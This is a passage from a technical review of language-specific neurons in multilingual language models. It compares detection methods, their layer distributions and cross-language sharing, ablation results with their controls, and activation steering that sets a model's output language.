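| Language | LAPE, 7 languages | LAPE, 21 languages | Distribution-aware, one language only | Distribution-aware, shared |
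|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 61 | 188 | 76 |
| Chinese | 715 | 681 | 27 | 376 |
| Japanese | 871 | 638 | 247 | 371 |
| French | 822 | 269 | 780 | 198 |
| Spanish | 619 | 298 | 616 | 220 |

Applied to seven languages, LAPE identifies more than 13 times as many neurons for French as for English. The distribution-aware method identifies less than four times as many when single-language and shared neurons are both counted. English still has the smallest total of the seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B and in two open models, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The shortage of English neurons therefore seems real but much smaller than LAPE suggests.

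The French count falls from 822 to 269 when the same formula, with the same 1% cut-off, is applied to the same model with 21 languages instead of seven. The fixed number of selected neurons is then spread over more languages, and French neurons that also fire for Italian or Portuguese, which are only on the longer list, may no longer be selected. The text also differs, since Gurgurov and colleagues used a large web corpus instead of Wikipedia. The seven-language counts, including those for Vietnamese and Indonesian, add up to exactly the number of neurons selected, so each neuron counts for only one language. In the 21-language study a neuron can count for several, which should make the French count larger rather than smaller.

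Changing the cut-off can reverse the order of languages. Gurgurov and colleagues find more neurons for Chinese than for Maltese at 1% (681 and 617), but far fewer at 5% (2,286 and 5,043). The count for English rises only from 61 to 151. Tibetan, which is probably rare in Llama 3.1's training data, has the most neurons at both cut-offs (1,492 and 5,687). Having many language-specific neurons evidently doesn't mean that a model knows a language well.

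### The U-shaped profile

The best-known result about location comes from Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers. Tang and colleagues report about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They call this distribution a skewed U. These counts are again summed over languages, so the 7,000 includes some neurons more than once.

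In their layer-by-layer counts, the later part of the U has two peaks. The total reaches about 760 neurons at layer 60, where French, Spanish and Indonesian account for 74%. It then falls to about 360 by layer 68 before rising to more than 1,800 in the last two layers. In the final layer, Chinese and Japanese make up just over half. So even in one model, the neurons for different languages are at somewhat different depths.

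Kojima and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Both the 1,000 units with the highest scores for a language and the 1,000 with the lowest were mostly in the first and last few layers. Units with middling scores were mostly in the middle layers, so the pattern doesn't merely reflect where the models have more units.

Later results fit this picture less well. Zhao and colleagues counted the language-specific units active in Mistral 7B while it processed queries in different languages. The count dipped in the middle layers for attention but stayed steady in the feed-forward blocks. Since their method doesn't compare languages, the steady feed-forward count may include units needed for several languages. Even so, a pattern found in one type of block may not hold for the whole layer.

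Gurgurov and colleagues found most of the language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at 27 and 28. The first half of the model had few, apart from small increases around layers 3–4 and 8–9. They saw the same late concentration in Mistral Nemo and in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model. Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the final layers of their three models, while English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly across layers.

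### Why the profiles differ

Armstrong and colleagues suggest the training stage explains the difference. Llama 2 70B was a base model, trained only to predict text, while their models had also been through instruction tuning, further training on following requests. They propose that instruction tuning absorbs the early, input-side language processing into representations that languages share. They acknowledge the comparison is indirect because the model families also differ.

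Base models alone show most of the variation. The table below divides the layers of five base models into quarters and shows where the neurons selected by LAPE are. Its values are calculated from the layer counts in Tang and colleagues for the first three models and in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* for the other two.

| Base model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
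|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 27% | 7% | 22% | 44% |
| BLOOM 7B | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 4% | 24% | 67% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 14% | 2% | 20% | 64% |

(BLOOM has 30 layers, so its quarters are approximate. The first three rows count a neuron once for each of its languages.)

The early peak can be missing even without instruction tuning. BLOOM 7B, a base model, has almost no language-specific neurons in its early layers. In Mistral Nemo, also a base model, these neurons are concentrated in the late layers, as they are in the instruction-tuned Aya Expanse models. Instruction tuning might still weaken an early peak in a model that has one, which could be tested by applying the same score to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model.

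The share of English in the training data does not easily explain how many language-specific neurons a model has in its early layers. Llama 2's training data is about 90% English and BLOOM's is about a third, and a model trained mostly on English might need extra early neurons to deal with other languages. But Llama 3.1 is also trained mostly on English. Gurgurov and colleagues put the non-English part of its training data at about 5%, and only 5% of its LAPE neurons are in the first quarter of its layers. The models also differ in architecture and tokenizer. Llama 2 has a much smaller vocabulary than BLOOM or Llama 3.1, so it splits many non-English words into more pieces. Its early layers may have to do more to put those pieces back together, though this is a conjecture.

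The mix of training languages seems to affect whether a model has language-specific units at all. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese Llama, a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, lacks them, and that Chinese dominates its processing of all languages.

The choice of score also affects the results, most clearly in BLOOM. LAPE finds practically no language-specific neurons in the first nine layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, while Kojima and colleagues find them concentrated in the first few layers of versions with 0.56 to 3 billion parameters. They report the same pattern across model sizes, so size is unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference. Unlike LAPE, their method also covers attention units and units whose output is unusually low for a language.

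In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of score has little effect on which layers the language-specific neurons are found in. Of the neurons LAPE identifies, 9% are in the first half of the model and 67% are in the last quarter. For the single-language neurons identified by the distribution-aware method, the figures are 7% and 80%. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes both distributions as U-shaped, but "late" would be a better description because so few of the neurons are in the early layers.

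The even spread of English neurons that Armstrong and colleagues report may come from how they build their lists. For each of the four domains, they take the 2% of neurons with the highest share, however low that share is. In Mistral 7B, this gives four lists of about 9,175 neurons each, or 36,700 entries in all. Only 0.84% of the model's neurons, about 3,850, pass the 60% threshold, so roughly nine in ten entries are neurons below it. If few neurons strongly prefer English, as the other studies suggest, the English list must consist mostly of neurons that prefer it weakly, and those could easily be anywhere in the model.

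In the feed-forward counts from both LAPE and the distribution-aware method, language-specific neurons are concentrated in the late layers and sparse in the second quarter of the network. The peak in the early layers is large in Llama 2, smaller in SmolLM3, and nearly or completely missing in the other models.

### Sharing between languages, families and scripts

Chinese shares its neurons more than any other language in the distribution-aware study. Of the neurons tied to Chinese, 93% are shared with at least one other language in Llama 3.1 8B, 88% in SmolLM3 3B and 83% in Qwen3 4B. In Llama, 232 of the 403 neurons tied to Chinese are shared with Japanese alone. Chinese and Japanese also form the largest group, with 355 neurons, in Aya-23 8B, which was trained specifically for multilingual use.

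French and Spanish share far fewer neurons than Chinese and Japanese do, even though French and Spanish are closely related and Chinese and Japanese belong to different families. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 20% of the French neurons and 26% of the Spanish ones belong to more than one language, and 129 belong to exactly these two. This suggests that sharing comes from common characters rather than common ancestry, but the sample includes only two languages with non-Latin scripts, which is too few to confirm this.

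Gurgurov and colleagues studied 21 languages, including Arabic, Russian, Korean, Hindi and Tibetan, and found more sharing within language families. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, or 67% to 69% of each language's total based on the paper's table of counts (the text gives 76.3% and 74.7%). Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, or 69% of the Dutch neurons and 55% of the Afrikaans ones. The languages in each pair also share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so the overlap could come from similar spelling as well as similar grammar.

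Languages in non-Latin scripts have more language-specific neurons in this study and share few of them with Latin-script languages. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons. A simpler possibility is that LAPE misses neurons for a script that most of the languages use. Fourteen of the 21 languages use the Latin alphabet, while Tibetan is the only one in its script. A neuron that fires only for Tibetan script has an entropy of zero, so LAPE will select it if it fires often enough. A neuron that fires equally for all Latin-script text has an entropy of $\ln 14 = 2.64$, close to the maximum of $\ln 21 = 3.04$, so LAPE will reject it. This would produce higher counts for non-Latin languages even if every script had equally many neurons.

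Two studies report almost no sharing, but their scores make sharing hard to detect. In the smallest XGLM model, Kojima and colleagues found that any two languages shared fewer than 5% of their 2,000 units each. Two random lists of 2,000 units would share about 18. The overlaps range from 21, for French and Japanese, to 93, for French and Chinese, while French and Spanish share 57. Most pairs are above chance, but the overlaps don't follow language family or script. Average precision penalises shared units, so the true overlap may be larger.

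Armstrong and colleagues measure overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The highest value for any pair is 0.0029, for Spanish and Chinese in Mistral 7B. Two random lists, each with 2% of the neurons, would give about 0.010, so the real lists overlap less than chance. This is largely a result of how the score is defined, because a neuron's four shares add up to 1 and a high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese. So the near-zero overlap is weak evidence that the model uses separate neurons for different languages.

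Tang and colleagues also report that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language, but their counts don't show this trend. The average selected neuron belongs to 1.4 languages in Llama 2 7B and 1.5 in Llama 2 70B.

Which languages share neurons may depend more on the training mix than on model size. In Llama 3.1 8B, 29% of the neurons tied to English also belong to another language, most often to both French and Spanish. In Qwen3 4B, 64% do, most often to Chinese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes this to Qwen3's heavy training on Chinese, which would make Chinese a second major language alongside English.

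## What happens to a language when its neurons are switched off?

Neurons listed as French show unusual activity on French text, but the model might read and write French equally well without them. To test this, researchers ablate all the listed neurons at once and measure the model's performance in French and other languages. Their results range from near-total loss of a language to no effect. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tests, the control sets and the value that replaces the neurons' activity.

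### The damage matrix

Researchers usually arrange ablation results in a damage matrix. Each row is one language's set of ablated neurons, each column is a test language, and each cell is the resulting loss of performance. If each set matters only for its own language, the values are large on the diagonal and near zero elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Before they switched off any neurons, the average scores ranged from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how many points each score fell after they set a group of neurons to zero. A negative number means the score rose.

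| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **1.84** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | **1.69** | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | **1.50** | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | **0.96** | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | **1.32** | 0.06 |
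| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | **1.02** |
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

In the control (last row), switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference on average, but individual scores moved by up to 0.26 points in either direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The fall in Chinese, from 4.30 to 2.46, is about seven times as large.

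Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were zeroed, but some sets affected another language more than their own. Zeroing the Spanish set lowered the French score more than the Spanish one, and zeroing the Japanese set lowered the Chinese score slightly more than the Japanese one. Japanese had less room to fall, since it started less than two points above the bottom of the scale. Zeroing the French set also cut the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. The average loss was 1.39 points when a language's own set was zeroed and 0.63 when another language's was, a ratio of only about two to one.

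Some of this spread makes sense, because French and Spanish are closely related, and Chinese and Japanese share characters and, in this model, about a quarter of their neurons. The Vietnamese result is harder to explain. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons hurt Spanish and French as much as Vietnamese, though the three languages have little in common apart from the Latin alphabet. The experiment did not switch off English neurons or test performance in English.

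The effect of ablation looks more selective in the perplexity results from Tang and colleagues. In Llama 2 7B, ablating a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language, and the same pattern appeared in BLOOM, Mistral and two other models. As they selected more French neurons to ablate in the 70-billion-parameter model, French perplexity climbed, Spanish perplexity also rose noticeably, and the other languages changed little.

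### How demanding is a random control?

Zhao and colleagues reported the largest losses. They tested two 7-billion-parameter chat models on summarising news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order. In Vicuna, a model built on Llama 2, switching off about 0.13% of all units cut the average score from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random units left it at 26.7. Mistral 7B's score fell from 25.8 to 0.21, but only to 25.7 when the units were random.

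A score near zero means the output had almost nothing in common with the reference. Zhao and colleagues report that the models no longer produced meaningful text, but the score alone cannot establish this, because a good English summary of a Chinese article would also score close to zero.

This comparison tests each set only on its own language, so it cannot show whether the French units also matter for Russian or English. This is a serious gap because PLND can also pick units that matter for any text. Switching off such units would easily do more damage than switching off a random control set, since most units in a network have little effect individually.

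To guard against this problem, Armstrong and colleagues first exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity across all their texts, because zeroing those neurons harms everything the model does. The lists of neurons in the summarisation experiment are about that size, so a small group of neurons vital to the whole model could account for much of the collapse. The same study gives mixed evidence on this. English held up well when Zhao and colleagues switched off neurons in Vicuna's early layers, but fell as far as the other languages when they switched off neurons in the middle layers. A stricter control would switch off the neurons most important for English and test the model's French summaries.

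The number of random sets also matters, because a single set is an unreliable baseline on a small test. Armstrong and colleagues drew one random set of neurons per experiment. On a test of 150 maths problems, zeroing the random set lowered the score of Mistral 7B from 40.7% to 34.0%, but raised that of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small Alibaba model, from 30.7% to 36.0%. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance with 150 problems.

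### The cleanest separation

Armstrong and colleagues report the matrices closest to a pure diagonal, in which zeroing a set of neurons harms only the targeted text. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for each of the three languages and for code raised NLL on the targeted text by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in their three models, and changed it on the other texts by −0.01, −0.06 and 0.01 nats. These figures subtract the damage from zeroing a random set of neurons. A value near zero therefore means that zeroing the selected set caused about as much damage as zeroing random neurons, which may still be some damage.

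The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral 7B, where NLL rose by 8.58 nats, making perplexity more than 5,000 times as high. English NLL rose by 0.013 nats after the same ablation, so the model predicted English almost as well as with a random set of neurons switched off.

That one value also dominates Mistral's average. If the four values average 3.37 and Chinese is 8.58, the other three average only 1.63. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more heavily on their selective neurons, but much of this trend comes from the Chinese result in Mistral. The three models also come from different developers: Alibaba's Qwen has 1.5 billion parameters, Meta's Llama has 3 billion and Mistral has 7 billion.

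Training data could produce the same trend. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons most selective for Chinese raised Mistral's loss by 6.09 nats and Qwen's by 0.57. Chinese is probably a much larger part of Qwen's training data, and a model may spread a major language over more neurons. The English results fit this idea, since in all three models the damage to English grew most gradually as the ablated set got larger. Testing several sizes of one model family, trained on the same data, would distinguish between the two explanations.

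The type of text is a second confounder. The English came from Wikipedia articles, the code from short Python exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated sentence pairs. A "Spanish" neuron could therefore be responding partly to the type of text. The sample was also small, at 96 passages of 512 tokens per domain, and the researchers apparently used the same passages to select the neurons and to measure the damage.

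They used the same procedure to select neurons for academic subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities. Ablating these neurons harmed the targeted subject at most 2.4 times as much as the others, which provides some reassurance that the procedure does not produce a clean diagonal for every set of categories. But the subject questions were all in English and in a similar format, so we can learn little from them about the effect of using different kinds of text.

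*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measures damage on held-out Wikipedia articles and on FLORES+, a set of the same sentences translated into every language tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern of damage is the same on both. For English, NLL rose by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia and 1.87 on FLORES+. Differences in subject matter between languages are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least for the neurons this method identifies.

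### Selective neurons that a task does not need

Le and Li argue that neurons chosen by activity may be unnecessary for the language they respond to. They tested Vietnamese neurons in Llama 2 7B as part of a larger comparison that also covered LAPE and CRANE sets for English and Chinese. The table gives the fall in multiple-choice scores, in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
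|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random (range of three sets) | 0.9 to 3.3 | 2.0 to 3.1 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

In all nine comparisons, switching off the LAPE set did less harm than switching off the random set of the same size. One possible reason is that LAPE selects neurons that are rarely active in most languages. In Llama 2 7B, about two-thirds of the LAPE neurons are also in the first and last quarters of the layers, while random neurons are more likely to come from the middle.

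The CRANE sets did more damage, but not consistently to the language each set was meant to target. The Vietnamese set also damaged English, and the Chinese set harmed Chinese the least of the three. On the F1 measure that Le and Li devised to reward selective damage, the Chinese set scored 0.078 and the random set scored 0.153. Le and Li nevertheless claim that CRANE beat the random sets in every setting.

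The "English" set looks even less specific to English if we count only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 7B started 20.8 points above this level in English, 9.7 in Chinese and 12.2 in Vietnamese. Ablating the "English" set removed 53% of that margin in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. The model may need these neurons to answer questions in any language.

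The comparison between columns is weak because each language has a different test. The English and Chinese tests are exams on school and professional subjects, while the Vietnamese one tests reading comprehension. A set of neurons that mainly supports reading could therefore appear specific to Vietnamese.

Le and Li also repeated the open-question test from Tang and colleagues. Llama 2 7B scored only 1.9 in Vietnamese and 2.4 in Chinese before ablation, so its scores had little room to fall. The chat version started much higher, and they zeroed the same neurons in it that they had identified in the base model. Zeroing LAPE's Vietnamese set changed the Vietnamese score from 7.0 to 7.3, and zeroing its Chinese set changed the Chinese score from 6.8 to 6.7. Zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese to 4.9 and Chinese to 5.5, but left English almost unchanged at 7.9. This result is the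 best support for CRANE, though the chat experiment had no random sets for comparison.

This finding contradicts that of Tang and colleagues. Both groups used LAPE and set the neurons to zero, but the Chinese score fell by 1.84 points in one study and by 0.1 in the other. One model was ten times the size of the other, and in the study with the smaller drop, the neurons came from the base model rather than the chat model. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause is unknown.

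### Perplexity and task scores

A model can become much worse at predicting text and still pass a test. Suppose it gives the four options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with the rest going to other tokens. If an ablation makes all four probabilities ten times smaller, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer rises by 2.3 nats, but the model still chooses the same option because their order hasn't changed. Perplexity also depends on every word ending and particle in a text, many of which don't affect the answer to a question.

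Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks, then tested them in other languages. They report that setting language-specific neurons to zero raises perplexity considerably but does not significantly reduce task performance.

Their results support this on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Zeroing the LAPE sets lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But they also report large falls on XQuAD, where the model must answer questions from a passage. "Exact match" is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

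| Model | Language | Exact match, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vietnamese | 41 → 32 | 73.5 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hindi | 38 → 23 | 64.1 → 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 56 → 33 | 77.5 → 63.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 39 → 13 | 74.6 → 45.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 38 → 22 | 66.9 → 51.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Chinese | 47 → 14 | 74.9 → 53.3 |

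On XNLI the model only has to pick one of three labels, while on XQuAD it has to produce words in the target language. LAPE neurons lie mostly in the late layers of these two models, where we would expect the model to choose its words. This would explain why switching them off hurts performance on XQuAD but not on XNLI.

This comparison included no random sets of neurons, so some of the damage may come from zeroing neurons in general. The sets that Mondal and colleagues chose with their own percentile method provide a partial check. Zeroing these lowered exact match on XQuAD by at most five points and raised it slightly in two cases. Their claim therefore holds for those sets and for XNLI, but not for LAPE sets on XQuAD.

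A fairer test uses the same questions in every language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* does this with Belebele, the reading test that Le and Li used for Vietnamese. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the neurons that the paper's method assigned to one language raised NLL in that language by 1.20 nats on average, which makes perplexity 3.3 times as high. Reading accuracy in that language fell from 47.0% to 42.1%, a loss of 22% of the margin above guessing. Accuracy in the other languages did not change on average. The neurons therefore matter for comprehension, but the model keeps much of its reading ability even when perplexity rises sharply.

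LAPE sets also lowered Belebele scores in this experiment, by 2.8 points in the targeted language and 0.1 in the others. The effect is modest but selective, and it conflicts with the finding that LAPE neurons do not contribute to comprehension. The newer experiment uses a different model, covers seven languages instead of three, and does not set the neurons to zero.

### What should replace a neuron's activity?

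Setting a neuron to zero is a strong intervention only if its value is normally far from zero. The English neurons that the distribution-aware method finds in Llama 3.1 8B are normally close to zero on English text, so zeroing a typical one changes its value by only about 0.05. Replacing it with its average over the other languages, called mean replacement, changes it by 0.64.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the two replacements on the same sets of neurons. The table shows the rise in NLL, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the targeted language.

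| Language | LAPE set, zero | LAPE set, mean | Distribution-aware set, zero | Distribution-aware set, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Chinese | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Indonesian | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 1.72 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 1.60 |
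| Average | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Replacing neurons' values with zero does slightly more damage on average for the LAPE sets than for the distribution-aware sets, although the LAPE sets also contain about 50% more neurons. With mean replacement, the distribution-aware sets produce twice as much damage as the LAPE sets. Which method seems to find the more important neurons therefore depends partly on how researchers switch them off. The paper argues that zero replacement naturally suits a detection method based on whether a neuron is active, while mean replacement suits one based on the full range of its values. That is reasonable, but it makes mean replacement a favourable test for the paper's own method.

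Damage to English appears only when mean replacement is applied to the distribution-aware set. Most of these neurons are quiet on English text and active on other languages, so mean replacement turns them on. This may damage English by falsely signaling that the text is in another language, rather than by removing something the model uses for English. Setting the same neurons to zero hardly affects English, which fits this explanation.

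The same thing may happen on a smaller scale in other languages. The Spanish neurons' average value on other languages is −0.01, so replacing a typical Spanish neuron's value with its mean should have nearly the same effect as setting it to zero. Yet mean replacement does 11 times as much damage. A minority of neurons must be responsible, perhaps the 2% or so with a negative average on Spanish text, which mean replacement could also turn on. Ablating them separately would show whether this is right.

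In Chinese, by contrast, neither replacement does any harm with the distribution-aware set, which has only 27 neurons. But mean replacement of the 232 neurons that the method assigns jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised NLL by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. LAPE's Chinese set also affected Japanese. In this model, then, Chinese depends on a small set of neurons, but Japanese depends on nearly the same ones.

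Mean replacement also needs a better control than setting random neurons to their own averages. The selected neurons' values differ greatly between languages, so replacement shifts them a long way, and shifting any neuron that far might be harmful. The paper's control therefore used random neurons from the same layers, each shifted by as many standard deviations as its counterpart in the selected set. With three random draws, this raised NLL by only 0.013 nats on average, equally in targeted and other languages, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons. This rules out the size of the shift as the explanation, but not the false signal, because there is no reason to expect random neurons to carry one.

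Mondal and colleagues also question zeroing. They argue that zero may not be "off" and that a low value from the neuron's normal range is a better choice. When they held each neuron in their percentile sets at its 10th-percentile value in Mistral Nemo, exact match on XQuAD fell to 0 in all three languages. But holding many neurons at unusually low values for every token is not a normal state for the network either.

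Fixing neurons even at a typical value can hurt performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, fixing the Chinese LAPE neurons at their averages on Chinese text lowered exact match from 56 to 10, a larger drop than zeroing them caused. A neuron's variation from word to word may carry information that any constant removes. Here too, the measured damage depends on the score. In Mistral Nemo, the same treatment lowered exact match in Chinese from 47 to 24 but F1 only from 74.9 to 74.0, so most answers must have changed very little.

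### Activity, dependence and exclusive use

Detection methods such as LAPE establish only one of the three senses of "specific", that the neurons are more active for a given language. In the tests by Le and Li, the neurons LAPE selected were specific only in this sense, since the model did at least as well with them switched off as with random neurons switched off.

Most of the other experiments support the idea that a language depends on its neurons. In the matrix from Tang and colleagues, each language lost the most when its own set was switched off, and far more than when random neurons were. Armstrong and colleagues found even larger losses, and the confounders in their study cast more doubt on the cause of the damage than on whether it occurred. Zhao and colleagues also show that a language depends on the units, but give no evidence that the units serve one language more than another.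 The XQuAD losses also suggest dependence, but they are weaker evidence because there was no random control. The English neurons found by the distribution-aware method are an unusual case, because English depends on their staying inactive rather than on their output.

The evidence that these neurons serve only one language is much weaker. Switching off French neurons also damages Spanish, and switching off CRANE's Vietnamese set or the set that Chinese shares with Japanese also damages English. Armstrong and colleagues come closest to showing exclusive use, with near-zero values off the diagonal, but only for three languages and code.

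Neurons on a language list may also respond to what a text is about. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the LAPE formula to texts associated with six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers about values, and dialogues. On average, 56.7% of the neurons specific to a culture were not on the list for its language, and they report that interventions can affect culture separately from language. But each culture in the study is paired with one language, so a language neuron that narrowly missed LAPE's cut-off would count as purely cultural. The other 43.3% were on both lists, which is another reason to doubt that a "Persian neuron" deals only with the Persian language.

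## Can activating or training these neurons change or improve a language?

Besides switching off a language's neurons, researchers have increased their activation while the model runs and trained them on more text. Some want to control the output language, for example to stop a model from answering an Indonesian question in English, while others want to improve the model's Indonesian. Getting a model to answer in Indonesian does not necessarily make its Indonesian any better.

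### Overwriting activations

Kojima and colleagues prompted three models with only the start-of-text marker and sampled 100 continuations for each of six target languages. During generation, they fixed the model's 2,000 neurons for the target language at their median values on text in that language. They then used FastText to identify the language of each continuation. The table gives the percentage of continuations in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

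| Model | No steering | 1,000 highest-scoring units | 1,000 lowest-scoring units | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

The lowest-scoring units, whose output drops in the target language, strongly affect which language the model produces. In BLOOM, fixing the lowest-scoring Chinese units produced Chinese in 89% of samples, compared with 1% for the highest-scoring units.

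The averages include English, which Llama 2 wrote in 83% of samples without steering. In the other five languages, steering raised Llama 2's average from 0.8% to 25% and XGLM's from 3.2% to 88%. The fixed list of 2,000 units is a much smaller share of Llama 2 than of this XGLM model, which may explain part of the gap.

Producing text that fastText identifies as Spanish is also an easy standard to meet. One of XGLM's steered Spanish samples was just a list of South American countries, with several repeated. Fixing more units generally raised the success rate until the number fixed reached somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, the text deteriorated and eventually became unrecognisable as the target language.

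In a harder test, the models had to translate an English sentence "into a target language" that the prompt did not name. Llama 2 did best. Steering raised the share of its outputs in the intended language from 1% to 67% on average, and many were real translations. XGLM and BLOOM sometimes switched language but rarely translated. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German units were held at fixed values.

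Kojima and colleagues also tried prompts that named the language. The table shows Llama 2's results for German and Japanese. BLEU measures translation quality on a scale of 0 to 100, based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Prompt and intervention | German: % in language | German: BLEU | Japanese: % in language | Japanese: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
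| Language not named | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not named, units for that language fixed | 66 | 17.7 | 58 | 10.4 |
| Language named | 96 | 32.8 | 100 | 24.3 |
| Named, units for that language fixed | 99 | 24.4 | 99 | 19.7 |

Naming the language in the prompt worked much better than steering, and adding steering to such a prompt lowered translation quality. When the two conflicted, the prompt usually determined the output language. In seven of eight cases where the prompt asked for German or Japanese and the researchers fixed another language's units, the other language appeared in at most 3% of outputs. In the eighth case, with the Chinese units fixed, Llama 2 answered 96% of requests for Japanese in Chinese, perhaps because these two languages share more units in this model than other pairs do.

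### Keeping the reply in the user's language

Steering has a more practical use when the model replies in a different language from the question. Tang and colleagues also ran their open-question test on Llama 2 70B with each language's neurons raised to their average activation in that language. The share of replies in the right language rose from 70% to 96% on average. Indonesian improved the most, from 40% to 99%.

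They also describe the improvement in quality as remarkable, but their scores hardly support this. The average score from GPT-4 rose from 3.79 to 3.95 out of 10. Spanish gained 0.51 points, while the other changes ranged from −0.13 to +0.27. Most of these changes are no larger than those from switching off random neurons, so they could be noise. The Indonesian score rose only from 4.16 to 4.28, even though most replies were in the wrong language before steering. GPT-4's scores apparently depended little on the language of a reply.

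In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues add to each neuron's current value its average on target-language text, instead of replacing the value, to preserve the neuron's variation from token to token. For example, if a neuron averages 0.6 on French text and has values of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 on three tokens, replacement gives 0.6 each time, while addition gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. They can also set the activations of the input language's neurons to zero.

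They tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and trying to force an answer in a different language. The table shows the success rates for neurons from the 5% with the lowest LAPE scores.

| Treatment of the target language's neurons | Activate target only (%) | Also switch off input language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average | 32.8 | 42.8 |
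| Add the average | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Add the difference from other languages' average | 37.5 | 51.2 |

Addition scored about 10 to 13 points higher than replacement, and switching off the input language's neurons helped with every method. Even the best combination failed almost half the time. It worked better for languages such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German than for those that were probably rare in the training data. In a base model, some failures may come from a general weakness at answering questions rather than from the neurons.

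In the same study, Gurgurov and colleagues tested which languages Llama 3.1 8B would answer in when neurons for the most common ones were disabled. They gave the model 70 questions in English and disabled the neurons for more languages at each step. Without its English neurons, the model answered some questions in Spanish, French or Russian. After they disabled the French neurons as well, most answers were in Russian. Disabling those for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese too led to answers in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and then disabling those for German, Russian and Arabic led to answers in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers were still in English, French or Spanish throughout.

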